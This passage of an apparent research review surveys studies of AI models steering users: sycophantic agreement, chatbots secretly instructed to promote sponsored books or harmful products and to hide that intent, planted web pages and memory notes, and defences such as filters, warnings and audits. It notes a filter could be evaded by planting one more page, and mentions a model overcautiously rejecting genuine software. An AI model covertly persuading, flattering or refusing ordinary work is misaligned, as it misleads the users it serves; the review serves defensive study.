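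Two experiments then tested how agreement affects people. In the first, 804 participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. After talking to the supportive version, people rated their own behaviour about one point higher on a seven-point scale from wrong to right. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, and more likely to say they would use the model again.

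Participants also wrote down their impressions. Remarks that the model was objective, fair or free from bias were rare, at 7% for the supportive model and 8% for the critical one, so agreement did not make people noticeably more likely to call the AI objective. Some people called each version objective even though the researchers had told it which side to take.

These shares are rough. Nobody asked participants about objectivity, so the count misses everyone who thought the model was objective but wrote about something else. GPT-4o sorted the comments using a definition that included "not simply siding with the user", which favours the critical version. It would be a better test to ask participants directly, as Ballot and colleagues did about neutrality after debates on conspiracy theories.

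Ding and colleagues found a related pattern in their citation experiment, where people trusted answers to political questions more than other answers. The researchers suggest this is because people had phrased the political questions to fit their existing views. An assistant that accepts a question's premise can then appear to confirm it. This explanation comes from reading the questions and answers, and the experiment did not vary the phrasing of the questions.

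A model's agreement with users may also affect what they ask for. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) examined how often users ask a model to make a personal judgement or decision for them, rather than to give them information or ways of thinking about it. In data from 1,015 people in a longer study, those who talked to sycophantic or biased models made such requests more often. A user who asks "Which fund should I buy?" gives a manipulator a better opportunity than one who asks how to compare funds, because answering the first question means naming a product.

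### Trust earned by good answers

It is reasonable to rely on a source that is usually right, because nobody has time to verify everything. The philosopher Annette Baier's work suggests that trusting someone partly means not monitoring them. In an example from Ding and colleagues, each successful repair makes a customer more willing to leave a car with a mechanic without supervising the work, though the customer might still not trust the mechanic to prepare a tax return.

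Trust of this kind becomes a problem when it no longer depends on the particular answer. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* that people using AI search decided about as accurately as others when the model was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. Yazan found that whether people checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and not on properties of the answer. Neither experiment followed people as they developed that trust, so both are better evidence of its effects than of its origin.

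A low rate of checking does not always indicate strong trust. For *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 (19%) had cross-checked the answers, but fewer than half (30, or 48%) had followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites. Some people may not have bothered to check advice they never intended to follow.

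Even well-earned trust protects poorly against manipulation, because a good record is evidence only about problems that would have shown up in it. Suppose a user has received 200 good answers in a row. If a share m of the assistant's answers contains a problem that the user would notice, the chance of such a record is

(1 − m)²⁰⁰

| Possible problem | Share of answers in which the user would notice it | Chance of 200 good answers in a row |
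|---|---|---|
| Frequent errors | 1 in 10 | Less than one in a billion |
| Rare manipulation, always noticeable | 1 in 500 | 67% |
| Equally rare manipulation, noticed one time in four | 1 in 2,000 | 90% |
| Manipulation only of pension advice, which the user has never requested | 0 | 100% |

The record practically rules out frequent errors, which justifies much everyday reliance, but it is weak evidence about the other three cases. A user might initially think it equally likely that the assistant is unmanipulated or that someone has manipulated one in 500 of its answers. After 200 good answers, the probability of manipulation should fall only from 50% to 40% (0.67 ÷ 1.67), assuming the user would recognise every manipulated answer. If the user would notice only one in four, it should fall to about 47%.

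An assistant's track record is even less informative when the manipulation targets only certain topics. A seller of pension funds has no reason to interfere with answers about recipes or spelling, and benefits when those answers are good, because they keep people using the assistant and make them less likely to check what it says. Past answers about pensions may not help much either, because a user who never notices a fund's high costs may count the recommendation as a good answer.

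## Do people notice manipulated advice, and do they follow it?

In experiments, most people don't notice when an AI assistant is steering them, and many follow its advice. The qualities that make an assistant seem impartial also make the steering hard to notice, and the answer itself may not reveal it. In Omar's test, for example, models mentioned the drug advertisement in fewer than a third of their free-text answers. The most detailed evidence on whether people notice steering and follow it comes from a study in which participants chose a book.

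### Choosing a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments run in January and February 2026. Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their predictions and methods in advance. The 2,012 participants, all Americans who regularly read e-books, each picked one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

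| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

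Listing the sponsored books first made little difference, but the instruction to persuade led about 34 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book. Results did not differ clearly between the five models.

The models rarely lied outright. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, praised it, and added warnings about its competitors. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model discouraged the alternatives more strongly, although the experiment did not vary these tactics themselves. Checking the facts about the recommended book would not reveal that the model had undersold the rest.

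After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias. Those who had noticed some then named the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those named books that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. When the chatbot persuaded openly, 22.3% of participants noticed bias, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives the score in the table (0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179). The score is low mainly because most people noticed no bias. When the chatbot hid its intent, only 14.6% noticed bias. Hiding its intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but it still swayed far more people than a high place in the list did.

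Participants in the labelled group knew from the start that the chatbot would promote some books, and they saw which ones. More than half still chose a sponsored book. That share was 5.7 points lower than in the unlabelled group, but the difference could be due to chance. With about 400 people in each group, the results are consistent with anything from no effect to a reduction of roughly 12 points, so labels may help a little. The labelled group and the group whose chatbot hid its intent took part in the second experiment, about two weeks after the others, so comparisons with the earlier groups are slightly less reliable.

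Salvi and colleagues suggest that people took the label to describe the book and did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments. That might also explain why the detection score reached only 35.1% with the labels on the screen. Or people may have seen the label and not minded. Sponsorship was random, so the sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, and readers lost nothing by ignoring the label.

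Participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear differences between groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had faced persuasion, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. Among people who had used the search page, it fell by 1.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

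That choice also shows why an experiment with free e-books is weak evidence about medicines or savings. Around two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book they had just picked from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so they can't have cared much which book they got. The researchers had also asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. The effect on medical or financial choices could be smaller, because a patient, for example, has more reason to resist a bad recommendation and can ask a doctor. It could also be larger, because a patient knows less about blood pressure drugs than a regular reader knows about novels.

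An early experiment, *GenAI Advertising* by Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), also known as *Ads that Talk Back*, similarly found that people often missed advertising. Its 179 participants used a chatbot, which gave some of them answers that mentioned products matched to their interests. Even with a disclosure on the page, 49% noticed no advertisements. Participants often noticed the products without recognizing them as advertising. They rated answers with undisclosed advertising as more credible and helpful than answers with none, but found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive when it disclosed the advertising. Disclosure can evidently lower people's opinion of a chatbot, though the labels in the book experiment had little effect on what people chose.

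### Investments and supplements

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or personal conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that did not exist. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant and rated them again. When the assistant had hidden instructions to promote a harmful option, about 60% of purchase decisions moved to a harmful one. With a neutral assistant, the share was 36% according to the paper's abstract and 28% according to its results section. The difference is large either way, but many decisions also moved to a harmful option without any manipulation.

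Without being asked about hidden motives, 13.2% of these participants who discussed purchases with a manipulative assistant mentioned signs that it had them. When the assistant also had a list of established psychological tactics, the share rose to 28.9%, but participants did not make more harmful choices. Heavy-handed tactics may therefore expose a manipulator without adding influence, although each group had only about 39 people.

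*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. In the finance part, participants divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a small bonus on their plan. In the health part, they chose between two invented supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. Participants either discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which secretly argued for one option, or read cards that favoured one option.

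In finance, the model reversed people's preferences more often than the cards did, and more people staked their bonus. In health, it reversed more preferences only when it was instructed to use manipulative tactics such as fear or false urgency, and it did not make people significantly more willing to pay for a supplement. The cards were slanted too, so the experiment measures how much more a conversation persuades than one-sided reading does. The effect of slanted advice compared with balanced information could be larger. Results also differed between India and the other two countries, so a figure from one country may not hold in another.

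Sabour and colleagues suggest that people defer to AI on purchases because it seems objective about anything involving numbers. In their data, people who trusted AI more made somewhat more harmful purchase decisions, but this could be due to chance. They found clearer evidence that people with lower self-esteem were more susceptible. It is plausible that users follow financial advice because they think it is neutral, but this has not been tested directly.

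### Wrong medical advice

Experiments in medicine mostly use advice that is wrong but not meant to sell anything. They can show whether people follow bad advice, but not whether people would recognise a commercial motive.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 patients' questions and the doctors' answers from an online health service. They had GPT-3, an older model, answer the same questions, and four physicians rated its answers for accuracy. In one experiment, 96 people without medical training judged a sample of the answers without knowing who had written them.

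| Source of the answer | Considered it valid | Trust (1 to 5) | Would follow it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Model, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| Model, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

People rated the model's less accurate answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. The small advantage in the table could be due to chance. "Low accuracy" covered a wide range, since an answer fell into that group even if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said it was accurate. The participants were also imagining themselves as patients and only said what they would do.

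Some people do act on harmful AI advice. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* mentions a ChatGPT user who was hospitalized with bromism (bromide poisoning) after following the chatbot's advice on eating less salt, though nobody appears to have manipulated that answer.

Errors in AI advice can mislead doctors too. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference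 was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

Because the errors were planted, this trial is a fair model of tampering. The result is consistent with automation bias, since the doctors were free to ignore the AI. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues also found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

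### Slanted advice in a real hospital

The strongest evidence from outside the laboratory comes from a public hospital in Sichuan, China. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues offered a chatbot to a random half of patients who had booked appointments with certain doctors in June 2025. Nobody had designed it to sell anything, but its advice was one-sided. It attached a caution to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation in 94.5% of its mentions of tests. It usually raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned tests in 8.5% of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned them in 58.2% of its replies.

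The hospital's records then showed a shift in the same direction. Among patients with access to the chatbot, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and the share who had a test rose by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of patients with access had used it. If access did not affect those who didn't use it, the effect among users was about six times as large, with prescriptions falling by 27 points and tests rising by 16.

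These patients all saw a doctor after using the chatbot, and the treatment still changed. The effect was concentrated among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' views. A manipulator might therefore influence a prescription through the patient, even if the doctor never sees the AI's answer.

The researchers think the slant is a by-product of developers' fear of legal liability. It may have helped patients, since Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe, and the study found no sign of worse health in the following two weeks. The slant also may not account for the whole change, because the study compared a slanted chatbot with no chatbot. Neutral advice might also have informed patients better and led them to ask for fewer drugs.

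### When the AI is gone

Biased advice can also affect decisions that people later make alone. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had volunteers decide whether simulated tissue samples showed an invented disease, using a simple rule based on whether dark or light cells were in the majority. A fictitious AI labelled the samples correctly except for one type, which it always got wrong.

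In the second of three experiments, people advised by the AI misclassified 35% of the samples of that type, compared with 6% for people who worked alone. After the advice stopped, the people who had received it still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for the others. In the third experiment, the error rate barely fell, from 37% with the AI to 33% without it. Practising alone first did not protect people, whose error rate rose from 7% to 37% once the AI began to advise them.

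In the second experiment, 58% of the people with AI help said they had detected errors in its advice, and in the third, 80.7% of participants did. Evidently, people can notice errors in advice and still follow it. However, the task was artificial, and the later decisions came only minutes after the advice. The participants were not clinicians, and they were not told whether their answers were right, whereas a clinician might eventually learn this from a patient's recovery or decline.

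In the months after the Sichuan experiment, patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 points more likely to have diagnostic tests, though the fall in prescriptions had faded. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. The doctors' habits did not change.

### People who check, ignore or overrule the advice

Users do not simply obey. One way to measure how far they move is the weight of advice:

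w = (B − A) ÷ (R − A)

Here A is the person's first estimate, R the recommendation and B the final estimate. Suppose someone plans to put 20% of their savings into a fund, an assistant recommends 80%, and they settle on 38%. The weight is (38 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20) = 0.3. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports that this is about the average in earlier studies of advice. In the paper's own experiment, 89 people estimated the proportions of two colours on a screen, and most averaged their own estimate with the machine's.

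It is reassuring that people kept part of their own judgement, but most gave advice no less weight when it was far from their first guess. If investors behave the same way, a more extreme recommendation moves them further, which gives a manipulator a reason to exaggerate. People also cannot average their own view with the advice when the choice is yes or no, such as whether to take a drug.

People's knowledge and the sources an AI shows them both seem to affect whether they resist bad advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians questions about skin conditions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose overall from 70.8% to 82.6%. In the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer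 31 times (64.6%).

Physicians' resistance to the AI's wrong answers depended on the citations. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the sources seemed to support the AI's, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, and since the physicians judged the sources themselves, some may have seen support because the AI's answer had already partly convinced them. The result is still worrying because planted web pages are written to support the claim.

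People are more likely to resist AI advice when the reasons given for it are poor. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications. Warnings about accuracy can also help people resist bad advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received partly wrong advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and those who also saw ratings of its likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't.

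Patients often put a doctor's judgement above the AI's. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, patients rarely sided with the AI when it disagreed with a doctor, and most asked for clarification or consulted another doctor. This trust in doctors protects only people who bring the AI's advice to one. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, a survey of 115 patients and relatives, 39.1% trusted AI health information less than traditional sources and 6.1% trusted it more, but 78.3% had never discussed it with a health professional.

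Many chatbot users think they should verify answers but don't do so regularly. The security company F-Secure (2026) found that 89.5% considered verification fully or mostly their own responsibility, but only 29.9% checked regularly and 35.5% did so rarely or never. F-Secure sells protection against online threats, so it has an interest in such findings.

Estimates of how many people act on AI advice vary. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), people from a representative British sample of 2,302 discussed their health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and 75% later reported following its advice. In Yun and Bickmore's survey, 48% of people who had used chatbots for health information had followed the advice. Both figures are self-reported, and the advice in the British study was mostly safe and often reasonable to follow.

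### From planted material to action

A rough calculation can combine these links. All the inputs here are invented. Suppose people ask an assistant 10,000 questions. In 5% of cases it meets planted material, in 25% of those it endorses the planted claim, and 40% of the users who receive such an endorsement believe it and act on it:

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 50 people

Some of the 50 might have bought the product anyway. If 10% of users would have bought it without the recommendation, the manipulation changed the behaviour of 30% of the 125 who received it, or about 38 people.

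The result is proportional to each input, so doubling any of them doubles the number of people. Exposure matters most in practice because it is the least certain:

| Questions that meet planted material (invented) | Answers that endorse it | People who act |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1% | 25 | 10 |
| 5% | 125 | 50 |
| 20% | 500 | 200 |

The other inputs have at least some evidence behind them. The average endorsement rate was 13.4% in SearchGEO and 42.7% in FORGE's main test, and the two self-reported figures for following advice were 48% and 75%. Using the higher endorsement rate instead of the lower one would roughly triple the result, while using the higher figure for following advice would multiply it by about 1.6. The exposure rates in the table differ by a factor of 200, and nobody has shown which is realistic for questions about medicines or pensions.

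Netcraft found that 1.7% of answers about login pages contained a malicious link. This comes closer than most tests to measuring how often assistants read malicious pages, but it covers only one kind of question and doesn't separate reading a bad page from repeating it. Measuring exposure alone would require a record of every page the assistant read, but outsiders usually see only the cited pages, which were about three out of 37 in a test by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. Researchers would then have to identify the planted pages, which is difficult because a good one looks like an ordinary review.

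Exposure is much easier to estimate when the operator is the manipulator, because a hidden instruction to favour a sponsor can accompany every question. In that case, with the other invented inputs unchanged, 1,000 of the 10,000 users would act on the manipulated advice.

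## What protects people from manipulated advice?

Most measures that stop manipulated advice also stop some honest advice. A filter for fake products can also remove genuine ones, and a warning can make people doubt good answers as well as bad ones. Researchers have measured how several defences built into assistants affect both manipulated and honest advice. There is much less evidence on checks users can make themselves, and hardly any on whether laws reduce manipulation.

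### Telling the model to be careful

The easiest defence to add is a short warning in the operator's hidden instructions. Luo and Chen told their twelve models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and to give more weight to claims that several sources support. With this warning, the models recommended the fake brand 10.5 percentage points more often on average. The increase averaged 24 points for the six closed models, which only their developers can run and modify, and was 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The six open models recommended the fake brand about 3 points less often.

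Luo and Chen suggest that the warning leads a model to consider a planted name it would otherwise have ignored. This would explain why the warning did the most damage in markets the models have good information about. It raised the fooled rate by 32 points for smartphones but lowered it by 11 for skincare. The warning also told models to look for agreement between sources, which could have favoured the fake brand because three altered pages named it.

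Warnings worked better in other tests. Chen and colleagues used a longer warning, based on guidance from the software security organisation OWASP, to tell models to examine sources, cross-check claims and look for injected instructions. They also tested the models in the standard set-up of the open-source assistant OpenClaw.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | With the warning | In OpenClaw's set-up |
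|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The warning helped all three models, though Gemini 3 Flash still endorsed the attacker's claim in about a quarter of cases. OpenClaw's set-up helped two models and made the third slightly worse. For pages that imitated an institution or expert, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's endorsement rate by 31.8 points. Operators therefore have to test a defence on the model and software they use.

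Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes an earlier test in which researchers slipped made-up medical terms into patient cases. A one-line reminder that the information might be inaccurate cut the resulting errors nearly in half, according to Medical Economics (2025). The reminder may have helped because no other source supported the made-up terms, whereas planted pages provide apparent support for false claims.

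### Checking claims before ranking products

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, tested a more demanding defence on 600 shopping questions. For each question, they rewrote one page the seller controlled to promote a product that suited the user less well than another, and kept all the other pages truthful. The rewritten pages raised the share of answers that placed the less suitable product in the top three by up to 83.2 percentage points.

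A warning reduced this harmful promotion by up to 15.1 points, and making the model check the evidence first reduced it by up to 39.2 points. Before ranking any products, the model had to list the important claims about each one and note which sources supported or contradicted them. For example, if a seller's page listed a login feature in a meeting app's cheapest plan but the pricing page excluded it from that plan, the model had to record the conflict.

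These are the largest reductions, not averages, and the recommendations were still worse than they were without manipulation. The method also needs a truthful page that contradicts the false one. The test always supplied truthful pages, but there may be none about an unfamiliar supplement or a breaking emergency.

### Filters and honest newcomers

Luo and Chen also tried removing suspicious recommendations after the model had made them. One filter kept a brand only if the same model could name it without reading any web pages. Another kept a brand only if it appeared on at least four of the ten pages. A third defence reordered the pages, putting licensed media and brands' own sites first and pages that anyone can write last.

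| Defence | Fake recommendations removed | Genuine recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep brands the model already knows | 95% | 68% on average (62% to 79%) |
| Keep brands on at least four pages | 90% | 63% on average (52% to 73%) |
| Put publicly writable pages last | 17% | None discarded |

The filters would remove even more genuine brands per fake in normal use, where fakes are rarer than in the test. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 recommended brands are fake. The four-page filter would remove 90 fakes and about 6,240 genuine brands, or 69 genuine brands for every fake. Luo and Chen had altered three pages and the filter required four, so a seller who planted a fourth could probably get past it.

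Both filters treat obscurity as a sign of fraud. An honest company that launched last month is absent from the model's training data and appears on few web pages, just like an invented one. A large company passes easily, even if its product is worse. Strict filters could therefore protect established brands from competition, while a fraudster with enough money could buy the pages needed to pass.

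A different kind of filter looks for passages that resemble one another too closely. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested one such filter, CoordGuard, on factual questions. In one version of the test, it cut the attack's success rate from 51.3% to 17.8%. But it also reduced accuracy on some ordinary questions with no attack. In 80% of those cases, there was only one source of evidence, which the filter mistook for a coordinated group. The same mistake could harm a small company if several websites repeated its single announcement.

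Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem in *ANTIDOTE* by changing how much repetition counts. They collected 131,459 reviews of 2,085 products from the Chinese shopping platforms JD and Taobao. Only about a fifth of the review text they sampled mentioned a concrete feature. Adding vague praise to the reviews of the lowest-ranked product was enough to raise its rank.

The defence runs in two parts. One searches several times for products with less common features, so that the model has a wider choice. The other reduces the reviews to specific claims, such as "the battery lasts all day", and records each claim as present or absent:

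x = 1 if at least one review makes the claim, and 0 if none does

Five hundred reviews that praise the battery then count the same as one. When Hou and colleagues added vague praise to every review of the lowest-ranked product, it rose by only two places under the full system. Invented claims about features were harder to stop. With GPT-5.5, the effect depended on how many of the product's reviews contained an invented claim:

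| Reviews with an invented claim | Places gained, no defence | Places gained, with claims counted once |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 10 |
| 60% | 28 | 13 |
| 100% | 40 | 14 |

The method limits how much an attacker gains by repeating a lie, but does not check whether the claim is true. It should disadvantage new products less than the four-page filter does, because ten reviews can mention as many different strengths as ten thousand. But it also discards useful information about how many people made each claim, so one false complaint from a competitor carries the same weight as the same complaint from 500 real customers. Counting each claim only once raised the text the models processed from about 87,000 to 150,000 tokens per recommendation, and the time from 20 to 23 seconds. The full system needed 197,000 tokens and 34 seconds.

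A model can also be overcautious without any filter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the genuine OpenClaw along with the fake add-ons. When Chen and colleagues rewrote four of the tasks so that the add-on would only read information, such as flight prices, Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw but still gave no useful answer in three of them.

In medicine and finance, operators could avoid part of the trade-off by having the assistant check for a licence or registration instead of popularity, since honest newcomers usually need one. This check would reject an invented drug and accept a new, approved one. Neither it nor the knowledge-graph check on medical answers would detect a sponsor's influence on the choice between two approved drugs.

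Hospitals can add safeguards around the model. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, propose that developers document where training data came from, that software screen both questions and answers, and that a clinician approve any consequential action. For example, an assistant could draft a change to a patient's medication but not enter it. None of these proposals has a measured effect. Clinician approval relies on clinicians noticing errors, and planted errors misled even trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

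### What users can check

Saved memories are the easiest thing to inspect. Microsoft advises users to open the assistant's settings, delete notes they don't remember creating and clear the memory after clicking a questionable link. They can also hover over a "Summarize with AI" button to see the address behind it. Deleting a planted note takes little effort and removes it from later conversations. But a planted note may only describe a website as a trusted source, and Microsoft did not measure how many users recognise such notes.

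Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references, but this may not work well. Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of their own answers to questions about consumer technology on a scale from 0 to 1. When an attack had succeeded, the models rated their own answers 0.61 on average, while a separate model that saw only the question and the answer rated them 0.30. When the attack had failed, the two ratings were close, at 0.80 and 0.75.

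A second assistant may therefore be better at critiquing the first one's answer than the first assistant itself. Asking the second assistant the original question is a weaker check. ChatGPT and Gemini probably won't find the same planted page, since Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that they shared only 5.4% of the websites they displayed for the same question. But recommendations vary so much that the two may disagree even if neither has been manipulated. They may also agree because they share a bias. In the study that Wanjek describes, five models favoured the same kinds of familiar drug brands.

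How users phrase a question can matter a great deal when the operator manipulates the advice. Maier and colleagues tried four additions to a user's request for a flight. Without any of them, ten open models recommended the expensive sponsored flight in 46.9% of cases.

| What the user added | Sponsored flight recommended |
|---|---|
| First compare all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |
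| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% |
| Act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% |

The most effective requests gave the model a clear rule for choosing. Asking it to play an independent adviser left it free to favour the sponsor, and two models did so about as often as they had without the request. Requests with a clear rule also worked better than a change to the operator's instructions. A hidden instruction from the operator to serve only the customer lowered how often GPT-4o favoured the sponsor from 45% to 26%, while a user's request for a comparison table lowered it to zero.

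The result may not hold for choices where price is not the main concern. A table also offers little protection against planted web pages, because a model that has read false specifications would include them.

Official sources help most with fraud. Someone can call the number on their bank card, type the bank's address themselves, look up an adviser in the financial regulator's register or read a storm alert on the weather service's own site. An official-looking web address in an assistant's answer doesn't prove that a telephone number is genuine, because scammers have planted their own numbers on hacked government and university websites. People also can't use official registers to find out which of two suitable drugs or funds is better for them.

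| Check | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading saved memories | A planted note | Planted pages, hidden instructions and advertising |
| Opening the cited sources | Invented or misreported sources | A planted page that the assistant summarised accurately |
| Asking a second assistant | A false claim that only one assistant found | Preferences that the models share |
| Asking for a comparison by a clear rule | An operator's preference for a sponsor | False facts in the comparison |
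| Using an official register or number | Fake firms, drugs, login pages and telephone lines | Steering between legitimate products |

### Warnings, pauses and training

A good warning makes people reject manipulated advice without making them reject sound advice. One way to measure this is

D = P(follows sound advice) − P(follows manipulated advice)

If people follow 70% of sound advice and 60% of manipulated advice, the difference, D, is 10 points. A warning that lowers both figures by 20 points prevents some harm, but D stays at 10 because people are no better at telling the two kinds of advice apart. A warning that lowers the original figures to 65% and 30% raises D to 35 points.

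Some warnings seem to create only general distrust, as statements of the model's confidence did in *Human Trust in AI Search*. In the book experiment, "Sponsored" labels led more people to notice the promotion but had little effect on what people chose.

The best result for selective warnings comes from a second experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues. They coloured parts of an assistant's answer according to the model's confidence. People spotted incorrect information much more often and made more accurate decisions, while most other measures barely changed. However, the colours depend on the model being less confident when it is wrong. They would probably not reveal the influence of a drug advertisement, since the models' stated confidence in Omar's study was the same with and without one.

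Making people pause before they see AI advice can also reduce misplaced trust. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 people. Those who had to make their own decision first, wait for the advice or ask to see it relied less on wrong advice than those who received it with an explanation straight away. But participants liked the most effective designs least, which gives a company a reason not to use them. People who enjoy thinking hard also benefited more from the designs than other people did.

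Evidence on training is weaker. The Pakistani trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done worse without their course. In another experiment, accuracy ratings shown beside the advice helped physicians, so a prompt when they are deciding may work better than a course taken weeks earlier. Nobody has compared the two for manipulated advice.

### Testing assistants from outside

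Testers can detect an advertiser's influence by asking the same question many times with and without the promotional material. According to Shryock, the researchers who studied drug advertising want developers and health systems to run this test routinely. They also want operators to disclose when a model has received advertising and to keep that advertising separate from clinical advice.

The number of answers needed depends on the size of the shift. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₀ to p₁ at the usual level of statistical significance, a tester needs about this many independent answers to each version:

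n = 7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The value of n is about 236 for the average shift in the drug study, from 35% to 47.6%, and about 4,030 for a shift from 35% to 38%. A modest audit would probably miss a small influence, even though that influence could affect many people if millions ask the question.

The two versions must also differ only in the promotion. Wen and colleagues compared each manipulated page with a truthful page in the same ten-line format, so that length and layout would not affect the comparison. The answer options need care too, because they can change the results. *Beyond Binary Audits* (2026) tested four models on pain treatment after surgery. Adding two options, a medium-length prescription and no prescription, lowered the models' accuracy on dosage by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the patients were unchanged. Accuracy still fell by 0.14 when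 the models could consult treatment guidelines. A drug advertisement might likewise have a different effect if the model could choose from eight drugs instead of four, or could choose no drug.

Outsiders who check AI recommendations for bias usually test a programming interface, where they can control the model and its input, rather than the product people use. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared the two, ChatGPT's versions cited no website in common in 60.9% of cases, and Gemini's in 43.4%. ChatGPT's programming interface cited manufacturers more often, while its public site cited technology publications such as TechRadar more often. A test of one version could therefore miss a bias in the other. ChatGPT's public site also didn't show logged-out users which model had answered.

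Outsiders also cannot switch off advertising in ChatGPT while keeping everything else the same. They could compare free and paid accounts, but the accounts may use different models. OpenAI could run a controlled test itself and let an independent auditor inspect the records.

European law may make it easier to check whether advertising affects ChatGPT's answers. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. The designation requires its provider to assess risks to consumers, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. These duties start four months after designation, so they have not yet produced an audit that could settle the question.

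### Rules on hidden advertising

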